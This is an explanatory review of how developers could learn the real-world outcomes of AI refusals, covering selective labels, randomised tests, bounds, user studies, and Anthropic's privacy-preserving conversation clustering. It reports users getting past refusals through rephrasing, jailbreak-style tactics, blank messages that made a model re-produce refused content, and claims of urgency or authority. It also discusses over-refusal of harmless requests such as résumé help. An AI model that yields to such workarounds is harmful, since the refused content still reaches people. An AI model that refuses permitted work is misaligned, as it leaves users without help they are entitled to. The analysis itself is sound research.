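# Privacy-Preserving Outcome Feedback for AI Refusal and Safety Policies

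## What is outcome feedback, and what do developers see today?

Outcome feedback is information that a developer receives about what happened to people after they used its AI model, and that can change which requests the model refuses. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their models to decline some requests for safety reasons. A *refusal* may cover a whole request or only the dangerous part of it. A *completion* is the answer the model gives when it does not refuse. Either can help or hurt someone. The *outcome* is what happens after the conversation ends, such as an injury, an avoided injury, or help from another source. Developers have detailed records of what their models write but know very little about outcomes.

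Users tend to count more responses as refusals than developers do. Tang, Qian and colleagues (*Beyond the Single Turn*, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, both users of chatbots for mental-health support and mental-health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Their definition of refusal covers any response that fails, openly or implicitly, to engage with a request in the way the context led the user to expect. Interviewees distinguished "hard" refusals, such as a flat apology, from "soft" ones that steer the conversation elsewhere. One preferred hard refusals because she could at least tell that something she wrote had triggered the system. Soft refusals are also harder to measure, since a developer who searches its logs for apologies will miss them.

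### Where a developer can change a refusal rule

A refusal rule is anything that determines which requests the model refuses. A developer can adjust it by changing the written policy, the model's training or the safety classifiers.

OpenAI publishes its written policy as the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to follow instructions except in certain categories, which require a refusal or a "safe completion". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which users can. The Model Spec is partly a target, because training may lag behind it.

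*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the way it trained models to follow its content policy for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend, which made their behaviour brittle. The older model o3, for example, gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance when the request sounded neutral, but refused to give them when the wording sounded more suspicious. The newer method grades the response instead. The reward is the product of two scores, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* runs from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and *s* runs from 0 for a severe breach of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. A severely unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful one gets little. GPT-5, trained this way, withheld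 the figures for the pyrotechnic charge and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers.

A safety classifier is a separate model that scores conversations for possible harm and can block or flag them. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable, an older, less capable model answered instead. These "fallbacks" occurred in under 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, cutting biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

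That was a large change to a refusal rule. To support it, Anthropic cites expert feedback and tests showing that the new classifier still generally fired on dangerous material, but it doesn't mention outcomes. OpenAI lists similar reasons for changing the Model Spec: public feedback, problems its staff notice in development and testing, changes in higher-level safety policy, and new products. OpenAI also concedes that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use"; the people who write the rules mostly don't know these things either.

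### Four cells, poorly lit

The model answers or refuses, and harm follows or does not. That makes four kinds of case.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **The model answers** | The developer has a conversation that may look ordinary, unless a classifier flags it. News of the harm arrives late or never, through a complaint, a journalist or a court. | The developer has an ordinary conversation, perhaps with a thumbs-up. |
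| **The model refuses** | The developer sees the refusal and perhaps the end of the session. It rarely learns that the person came to harm anyway. | The developer sees the same thing, sometimes with a thumbs-down, a rephrased request or an appeal. |

Developers can seldom tell from the text of a conversation which cell of the top row it belongs in. For example, two people can receive the same answer about a drug dose, and only one of them overdoses.

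In the bottom right, a refusal that prevented an injury looks the same as an *over-refusal*, where the model declined a request that would have done no harm if answered. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened if the model had answered, which is one form of the problem statisticians call selective labels.

Harm can follow a refusal in several ways. The person may get the dangerous information elsewhere (*displacement*) or go without help that would have protected them. The refusal itself may also do harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that a chatbot that abruptly ends what had felt like therapy may isolate a person in severe distress, and that this psychological harm may raise the risk of physical harm. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how often this happens.

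A case can also move to a different cell over time. Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate the effect of refusals in sample scenarios on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the first minutes and hours and 4.07 for the longer term. These ratings are opinions about scenarios drawn largely from news stories and Reddit posts that lean negative, so they are weak evidence of how common harm is. But one interviewee described the same shift in his own experience. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance and later decided that it had been right, so a developer that asked him the same evening would have recorded a different answer from one that asked later.

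### Four grades of evidence

What a developer can learn about these cells comes in four grades, which differ in how close they are to the outcome.

*Proxy signals* are things the developer observes inside the product and uses as stand-ins for an outcome. For example, the blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a notice in which Anthropic asks users who think a classifier wrongly flagged their request to click thumbs-down on the fallback. The click shows that someone was dissatisfied, but it doesn't establish that the classifier was wrong, because a person whose dangerous request it rightly stopped has the same reason to click.

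*Users' own reports* are what users say happened to them. In an interview with Tang and colleagues, one user said that after ChatGPT refused her, she turned to Google's Gemini, which could at least "guide me somehow". OpenAI's records of her conversation would not have included that. Anthropic's notice also mentions an appeal form, where a user could choose to explain what happened next.

*Partners' reports* come from organisations outside the developer, such as hospitals and hotlines, that see harm in the course of their work. Tang and colleagues surveyed 21 mental-health professionals about the kind of information partners could supply. They asked whether the professionals knew of clients who had encountered refusals while seeking support, and told them to stay within client confidentiality. These professionals were answering researchers, but a clinic that gave the same information to a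 developer under agreed rules would be a *trusted partner*.

*Measured outcomes* are counts of the event itself in a defined group of people, whether or not any of them chose to report it. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from web search, where only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching about suicide call the line. Calling is a step towards help, and whether the call did any good is a further outcome that is harder to count.

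### Why benchmarks do not fill the gap

Developers publish precise numbers about refusals, but these are not evidence about harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, reports two such numbers. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful test prompts for which the model gave no help with the harm. The over-refusal rate is the share of sensitive but acceptable prompts that it declined. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 99.53% and an over-refusal rate of 0.34% when given the instructions it receives on Claude's consumer site. Without those instructions, the rates were 94.67% and 0%.

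Both rates compare a response with a judgement, made in advance, about what the model ought to do. In one failure from the first test, the model was asked for an injection dose, declined to name one, and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict graders flagged many such responses for their procedural detail, even though a good number actively discouraged drug use. The grade does not depend on whether such advice prevents infections or makes injecting easier, which is an empirical question about drug users.

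The rates may not reflect the refusals users see, because Anthropic ran these tests without the safety classifiers that surround the product. On the same benchmark, the earlier Fable 5 over-refused only 0.59% of acceptable prompts on the consumer site, yet Anthropic had launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biology student using it in June 2026 would have seen far more refusals than the benchmark rate suggests.

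Tests on real prompts do not measure outcomes either. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on roughly 9,000 anonymised prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which are more realistic than invented ones. They generated four new responses to each prompt and had a model grade them for safety, defined as keeping to the content policy. The people who wrote the prompts never received these responses, so there were no consequences to measure.

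### What happens after a user turns down a crisis line

Refusals in mental-health conversations often end by pointing the user to a crisis line or a professional. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In an October 2026 study, Nepal and colleagues examined what chatbots do when the user declines such a referral. Their study shows how much careful testing of behaviour can reveal, as well as the limits of that testing.

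The researchers tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 for each chatbot. A simulated user opened with one of 15 statements that clinicians had adapted from a standard suicide-risk scale, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "I don't want to talk to anyone else." The simulated user then changed the subject to medieval history, to test whether the chatbot would return to the recommendation unprompted. The main measure, persistence, was the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help.

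In 99.7% of conversations the chatbot recommended help in its first reply, so a benchmark that ended there would have found almost no difference between the 17 chatbots. Their later replies differed widely. On a scale that goes up to 10, mean persistence ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly always dropped the recommendation at once, to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer version persisted less in all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, and persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines, but the data don't show why.

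The other measures give mixed results, so persistence doesn't work as a safety score by itself. While the user was declining help, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 2% of its replies, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in all of its replies. On the other hand, the chatbots that gave up sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, contrary to the training that teaches laypeople to connect a suicidal person with help. The chatbots asked what was keeping the user from seeking help in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek it.

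Nobody knows which of these patterns would lead more people to call, and Nepal and colleagues say clearly that the effect on help-seeking remains untested. The user was a script with no age or history, which declined in the same words each time and could not be persuaded. The researchers also reached the models through programming interfaces, and the consumer apps may behave differently because they have added instructions and safety layers. The interviews by Tang and colleagues suggest that the effect would vary considerably from person to person. The man who eventually accepted ChatGPT's advice lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. Another interviewee avoided 988, the US crisis line, because it had once checked her location, so repeating the recommendation might not have helped her.

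### The most useful conversations are the most private

To find out whether a person got help, someone has to connect a conversation with a later event in that person's life. This would matter most for conversations about health, self-harm, violence and abuse, which people also have the most reason to keep private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the tool now called Anthropic Insights, describes a basic tension between protecting users' privacy and the developer's need to understand how people use its systems. Tracking outcomes increases that tension because the developer needs to know about the person as well as the chat.

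When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every instance of human access and to use the data only for safety. One stated purpose was to find and reduce false positives, so users gave up some privacy partly to get fewer mistaken refusals. This kind of retention still covers only what people typed. One clinician in the study by Tang and colleagues imagined users also leaving a phone number so that someone could call back and make sure they were all right. The call might well produce a real outcome report, but leaving the number would link it to a conversation about suicide.

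Collecting the evidence may also change what people are willing to say. One interviewee had found it easier to be honest with a chatbot because he did not have to worry about what others would think. After it refused him, he was no longer sure what "they're gonna use the information for".

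## Why are the effects of a refusal so hard to observe?

A judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released, and a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", is available only for people who received one of the possible decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a graduate student while advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. The company could check the algorithm's decisions where it was stricter than the human loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and repayment records existed. It couldn't check the decisions where the algorithm was more lenient, because the officers had not made those loans.

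The missing labels matter more because refusals aren't random. Decision-makers refuse the cases that look bad, so the accepted cases are a poor guide to the rest. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a lender who retrains a model only on accepted applicants can end up as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows, even if the applicants themselves never change. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simplified case where all applicants look alike. A decision-maker who stops accepting them also stops learning about them, so early bad luck can leave a mistaken rejection uncorrected. If future rewards count for less than present ones, the best policy starts out lenient and becomes stricter as evidence accumulates. Similarly, a developer whose model refuses every question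 of a certain kind stops learning what effects answers to those questions would have.

### A refused user still has an outcome

Research on selective labels usually leaves out what happens after a rejection. D'Amour explains that the standard set-up assigns a denied loan a known, fixed outcome and then ignores it, since nobody can default on a loan they never received. Wei supposes that applicants lose something when they are rejected, but calls that loss unknowable, treats it as constant and sets it to zero. These simplifications are reasonable for a lender that is counting defaults.

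It doesn't work for refusals. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together still has both medicines after the model declines to answer. She may take them anyway, call a pharmacist or ask another chatbot. Since unmet need or displacement can harm her too, the quantity that matters for a refusal rule is a difference:

*effect of answering = harm if answered − harm if refused*

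Researchers can observe at most one of two outcomes for each person, either what happens after a refusal or what happens without one. Bail decisions resemble refusals more closely than lending decisions do, because detention has consequences of its own. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied how pretrial detention affects conviction, future crime and employment.

Courts generally find out if a released defendant fails to appear, whereas a developer usually lacks even the first term, harm if answered.

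### An invented example: mixing medicines

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 questions a month about mixing medicines, each from a different person, and refuses 20,000 of them.

| | Questions a month | Harms if answered | Harms if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers now | 80,000 | 8 (1 in 10,000) | Not needed here |
| The model refuses now | 20,000 | 10 (5 in 10,000) | 4 (2 in 10,000) |

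There are now 12 harms a month, 8 after answers and 4 after refusals. If the developer lifted the refusal, the 4 would rise to 10, adding 6 harms a month.

The developer can't observe the rate of 5 in 10,000 because the model has never answered those questions. It might instead use the rate among the questions the model does answer, which is 1 in 10,000. For 20,000 people, that rate gives 2 harms a month, compared with 4 under the refusal, so the developer would expect lifting the refusal to prevent 2 harms a month. This estimate has the wrong sign because the refused questions are more dangerous than the answered ones. The lending convention, which counts refusals as harmless, overstates the harm from lifting the refusal. A developer who used it would conclude that lifting the refusal adds 10 harms a month, when it adds 6, even if they knew the true risk of answering.

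A randomised test would avoid both errors. The developer would take the questions it now refuses, answer a random half and count the harms in each half. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates. The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 5 and 2 in 10,000, *n* comes to about 61,000. The two groups together need about 122,000 people, or six months of refused traffic.

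That calculation assumes the developer learns about every harm in both groups. If it learned of only one in ten, the observed rates would fall to 0.5 and 0.2 in 10,000. The test would then take about five years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by the end.

### Randomising only where the decision is close

Such a test faces an ethical objection as well as a practical one. The developer would deliberately give people answers that its own policy treats as dangerous. In the invented example, about 30 people in the answered group and about 12 in the refused group would come to harm, so the test would cause about 18 harms.

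The main reply is that refusing can also cause harm. If nobody knows whether answering or refusing is safer, continuing to refuse everyone also risks people's health, and nobody learns anything from it. This argument is strongest for borderline requests, where informed people disagree and the person asking bears the risk and can consent to it. It is weak for questions about explosives or pathogens, where one answer could injure many people who haven't consented.

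A developer could therefore randomise only requests that score close to its safety classifier's threshold, but it would learn only about those requests. If a tenth of the refused medicine questions were borderline, a test on them alone would take about five years, or longer if the difference in risk between answering and refusing were smaller near the threshold.

Chatbots already randomise some refusals by accident, because a model generates its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt one time and answer it another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment. The study used logs of 354,127 conversations with 15 models and measured whether the user sent another message, adjusting for the content of each prompt and for a moderation tool's estimate of its risk. In two of these conversations, Vicuna-13b, an openly available chatbot, received the same request for a violent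 gangster speech. It refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who carried on.

With this method, users get only the answers they would have received anyway. But it assumes that no unmeasured feature of a prompt affects both the model's decision and the user's next step, and wording typical of a jailbreak (an attempt to trick a model into not refusing) might affect both. The method also fails for very consistent models. Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate. The strictest refusal rules are therefore the hardest to study this way, though they are the ones a developer might most want to check.

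Researchers can also randomise something other than the risky decision. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, ran a trial that randomised whether a judge saw a computer's risk assessment of a defendant. The judge still made every bail decision, and seeing the assessment did not make those decisions more accurate. A chatbot developer could similarly keep the current policy on when to refuse and randomise what accompanies a refusal, such as the number of a poison centre. Both groups would receive a response that the current policy allows. The trial would show how to improve refusals, but it would not test whether the chatbot should refuse.

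### Comparing one refusal rule with another

Many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others, so a defendant whom one judge detained might have gone free under another. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this variation to compare bail judges with an algorithm.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out what such comparisons require. The judges must differ in how they decide, their assignment must be unrelated to hidden facts about the defendants, and a judge must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. Even then, an exact answer requires a further assumption, roughly that the defendants whose release depends most on the choice of judge are neither riskier nor safer than others for reasons missing from the data.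 Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for most purposes, and without it the data give only a range of possible answers.

For a developer, the equivalent of two judges would be two thresholds for the same classifier, each applied to a random half of users. Comparing two different models would not isolate the effect of refusals, because the models also differ in other ways. Kireyev points out that when companies build products on other firms' models, switching provider also changes capability, style, speed and cost.

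Comparisons can also go wrong when one decision-maker is stricter overall but not in every kind of case. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of three judges who find 59%, 54% and 51% of people liable for negligence. The first judge has the highest overall rate but finds only 5% of careful people liable, while the third finds 45% of them liable. A researcher who assumed that the first judge was stricter with everyone would misestimate how a finding of liability affects careful people. Improved classifiers may well resemble the first judge, because they are meant to catch more dangerous requests and fewer harmless ones.

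If the developer changes the rule for everyone at once, it can compare outcomes before and after. Anthropic's rewrite of its biology classifier in August 2026 made such a comparison possible. The simplest method, comparing all questions before the change with all questions after it, is very inefficient. In the medicine example, lifting the refusal would raise the overall rate from 12 to 18 harms per 100,000 questions. Detecting that difference would take about 654,000 questions under each rule, or 13 months of traffic in total, because the 80,000 questions that the model answers either way only add noise.

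Automation can reduce the noise. D'Amour points out that researchers can run an automated system on old cases, whereas a loan officer can't decide the same case again without remembering it or knowing how it turned out. A developer could run its old classifier on new questions and compare those it would have refused with those it did refuse before the change. That brings the total back to six months, divided between the periods before and after the change.

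Before-and-after studies can mislead when something else relevant changes at the same time, as often happens with AI products. Kireyev estimated the effect of a refusal for three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024. The refusal rate for the riskiest prompts rose from 11% to 42% and then fell to 26%, while refusals reduced the number of further messages by less with each version. Users also adapt. Someone who has learned which phrases trigger a refusal will word the next question differently, so the questions asked before and after a change are not quite the same.

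A developer can avoid part of this problem by giving a new rule to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months before the rest. This also addresses much of the ethical objection, because the developer has already decided to give everyone the answers that the first group receives.

### Using expert agreement and bounds

Some refused cases have no counterpart among the answered ones, because every decision-maker refuses them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling such gaps with the experts' own judgement. They used 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decided which referrals to investigate, and the data included the outcome, whether the child was later placed outside the home, only for those referrals. If a referral had less than a 5% chance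 of being investigated, the researchers treated the workers' shared judgement of low risk as the true outcome.

The method assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can also come from shared misconceptions or biases. On the county's real data the method made little difference to overall accuracy, partly because few referrals were clear enough for it to apply.

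For questions about medicines, pharmacists could reasonably estimate how dangerous a drug combination is, which helps in estimating the harm from answering. But they have no special knowledge of what people do after a chatbot refuses to help, so agreement among them is much weaker evidence of the harm from refusing.

The most cautious remedy is to calculate *bounds*, the best and worst results consistent with the data. D'Amour shows that when the data come from one system's decisions, the gap between the bounds grows in proportion to the share of cases that the current system refuses and the new one would accept. These bounds are almost useless when harms are rare. In the medicine example, if the developer knows only that 4 harms a month follow refusals, lifting the rule could prevent all 4 or add up to 19,996.

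Outside knowledge can narrow the range. Valdrighi and colleagues start from an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each outcome, and their guarantees become tighter as those limits do. If toxicologists were confident that answering the refused questions would harm between 1 and 10 people in 10,000, lifting the rule would lead to somewhere between 2 fewer and 16 more harms a month. The developer still wouldn't know whether lifting the rule would increase or reduce harm. To learn that, they would need to find out whether the true rate of harm from answering is above or below 2 in 10,000, the rate at which harm follows a refusal.

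### What users do after a refusal

Because harms are so hard to count, most studies of refusals measure something easier to observe. Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and user group. A refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of these combinations and had no distinguishable effect in the other six.

The study also shows that a simple comparison can be misleading. Among users of Koala-13b, another open chatbot, those who were refused were 21 points less likely to continue than those who were answered. Adjusting for what users had asked reduced the gap to 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. The effects may not be the same size in ordinary products, since the logs come from two research-related platforms popular with enthusiasts and testers, and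 the newest model in them dates from April 2025.

Most users who stayed still wanted the same thing. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and 20% tried jailbreak-style tactics. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. Sending a blank message made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused. A developer that counts refusals will therefore overestimate how many people went without an answer.

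In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people in the United States roles with harmless or malicious motives. Each person rated eight responses, ranging from a flat refusal to full compliance, for a total of 3,840 ratings. A vague answer with general information and no usable detail caused less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. The assigned motive made little difference overall, and participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing someone malicious. In one analysis, participants playing malicious users who were correctly refused reacted more negatively than those playing harmless users who were wrongly refused. If real users behave the same way, a large number of complaints is poor evidence that a refusal rule is too strict.

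In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions and answers each. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, with or without a short explanation. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. Among people who saw two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. These refusals cited missing or conflicting information, so people might react differently to safety refusals.

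The form of a refusal also varies widely in practice. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the language of refusals, found that 55% offered an alternative and 39% provided one. An average effect of "refusal" mixes these with flat rejections. Kireyev's estimates have this limitation because they compare whatever refusals a model happened to give with whatever answers it gave.

### Where refused users go

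Neither Kireyev's logs nor the two rating experiments tracked what people did on other services. When a user stops typing after a refusal, she may have given up, phoned a pharmacist or opened a different chatbot, and the log looks the same in each case. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot project that collected people's chat transcripts and their own accounts of how things went, describes a similar choice after inadequate answers: abandon the task, switch tools or keep trying. One participant stopped because further troubleshooting "felt like it was too much work". Another sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, despite noticing that about 10% of the information was wrong. Someone reading only the transcripts could easily have misjudged both participants' experiences.

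Displacement limits what a refusal can prevent. In the medicine example, harm follows 2 in 10,000 refusals, and quite different situations could produce that number. Perhaps 40% of refused users find the same answer elsewhere, with the same risk of 5 in 10,000, and the rest come to no harm. In that case the harm comes from another company's answer, and better wording would help only if it persuaded people not to look further. Or perhaps nobody finds the answer elsewhere, and 2 in 10,000 are hurt because they went without advice. The developer could then help by offering safer information along with the refusal.

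We don't know how many refused users go elsewhere, or whether the advice they find is safer or more dangerous than the answer they were denied. The woman who told Tang and colleagues that she had turned to Gemini shows that displacement happens, but one interview can't show how often. The people most determined to get an answer may be the most likely to switch, and they may differ in risk from those who give up. Any estimate would soon be out of date, because displacement depends on which questions other services answer. If a popular competitor started refusing the same medicine questions, the effect of the first company's refusals would change even if its own rule stayed the same.

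## What can be learned from conversations without people reading them?

A developer's logs contain what people asked, what the model refused and how people replied, though they rarely show where refused users go. Staff who read the logs would see private conversations, and there are far too many to read. Anthropic instead has Claude read a large sample through a tool called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), which produces short descriptions and counts of common patterns. Analysts normally see only these descriptions and counts. Tamkin and colleagues, who built the tool, compare it to Google Trends.

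### From a conversation to a cluster

Maria, an invented user, runs a bakery in a small town. She asks Claude whether she can take a common painkiller with her lithium tablets, and Claude declines to answer.

The first step is *facet extraction*. A small, cheap Claude model reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, called facets, such as what the user wanted. The model has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details, so for Maria it might write that the user asked whether two medicines are safe together. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

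The next step is *clustering*. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups the answers whose numbers are close. Maria's question would probably end up with other questions about drug interactions, even if she had worded it unusually. The tool then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.

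A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence *summary*, again with instructions to omit private details. An automated *privacy audit* then rates each summary from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the tool removes clusters that score below 3.

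The result is a map of topics that an analyst can colour by any other facet, including how often Claude refused. The analyst could see that Claude refuses many questions about drug interactions without learning that Maria asked one. In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right topic, and 84% in a similar set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude tended to be evasive about those subjects. To test privacy, they ran the automated auditor, which had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. This fell to about 1.5% after facet extraction and to none in the cluster summaries.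 All these figures come from tests of models that Anthropic has since replaced.

### How clusters expose a classifier's mistakes

Anthropic has used the tool to help find errors in its safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024 and had Claude give each a "concern score" from 1 to 5 for how harmful it seemed. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the clusters where they disagreed were worth investigating.

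Some clusters had low concern scores but many flags, which suggested that the classifiers were flagging harmless conversations. In one, people asked for help with their résumés. Because résumés are full of personal information, the classifiers may have mistaken these requests for attempts to track or target someone. Others contained programming questions that touched on security, or the combat statistics of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags. For example, the classifiers often missed requests to translate sexually explicit material, although Anthropic's rules prohibited such content in any language.

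Looking at whole clusters helps because a single disagreement could be a mistake by either model. If the classifiers repeatedly flag résumés, the error is systematic, and an engineer can correct it without reading anyone's résumé. A developer could make the same comparison using refusals instead of flags to get a list of topics on which its model may be over-refusing.

But the comparison needs a reference answer, and Tamkin and colleagues used Claude's own concern score. They had checked it against human ratings of 200 conversations and found strong agreement on which were more worrying. Even so, if Claude and the classifiers make the same mistake, their scores will match and the cluster will look fine. Tamkin and colleagues advise treating the tool's output as leads that need further checking before anyone acts on them.

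How much that matters depends on the topic. Flagging résumé advice is clearly a mistake, even without outcome data. But for Maria's question, the concern score would be a model's guess about the danger, based on much the same text that led Claude to refuse.

### Safety runs have fewer protections

When Anthropic uses the tool for safety work, it removes some of the privacy layers. These runs have no minimum cluster size or privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, staff found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic said in its 2024 announcement of the tool that it didn't use the clusters for automated enforcement.

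"Privacy-preserving" therefore fairly describes the research runs but not every use of the tool. This matters for outcome feedback because someone who returns to tell Claude that she was hurt after a refusal cannot know which kind of run will include her message.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies. They were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude's consumer chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a programming tool.

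The researchers wrote the questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. Their agreements allowed them to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work for inaccuracies, breaches of users' privacy, its own confidential information, and anything that might help people break its rules.

For that last reason, Anthropic redacted or removed clusters that described how users got around its safeguards. These clusters accounted for less than 5% of the conversations in each study. The precaution is reasonable, but it is a drawback for research on refusals, because what people do to get around a refusal is part of its effect.

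Some of this behaviour is still visible in the Stanford results. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of conversations. In one cluster, users tried to push past refusals by claiming urgency or authority, or by appealing to emotion. The study doesn't report how much of the friction came from refusals, as opposed to vague requests, factual errors or things Claude couldn't do.

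Users took steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting Claude or supplying missing information. But the analysis covers only events within a single chat, so it is little help in measuring displacement.

The Oxford group's early results, which concern refusals more directly, show that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. This is consistent with Kireyev's logs, where users often repeated a refused request. Pushback, like a thumbs-down, doesn't show that a refusal was wrong. The finding also combines refusals with disagreements, and an argumentative user may provoke both.

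METR estimated how much time Claude saves programmers by having Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. It compared some such estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, and the two were correlated. An AI developer could similarly have a model predict, from the transcript alone, which refused users later found help. Before relying on the predictions, it could test them on a small group of users who had agreed to say what happened, perhaps through a tool such as Anthropic Interviewer.

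### The wording of a question can change the answer

Researchers who can't read the conversations have trouble noticing when Claude has misunderstood a question. Anthropic's staff deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude's data, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text.

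Shao and colleagues tried each question on ten WildChat conversations. At first Claude's labels matched their own only 56% of the time, so they rewrote the questions until all the labels matched. The perfect match is limited evidence of accuracy because they tuned the questions to the same ten conversations. Even on ten new conversations, Claude would get a perfect score about once in 18 attempts on a question it answers correctly 75% of the time.

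WildChat also contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had distorted them.

Questions about harm are especially prone to this. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in each one, however trivial. The instructions for naming clusters add to the problem because they slightly favour names that describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

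Part of the remedy is to let Claude answer that nothing is notable. Anthropic also recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, because two runs on the same conversations will produce different clusters. Fixed categories still need testing. The 2024 accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, and Anthropic warns against citing them for judgements about how Claude behaved.

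Labelling a conversation as a refusal takes judgement, and Claude could easily mistake a "soft" refusal for help. A developer that wants a reliable refusal rate would need to check Claude's labels against conversations that people have agreed to let its staff read.

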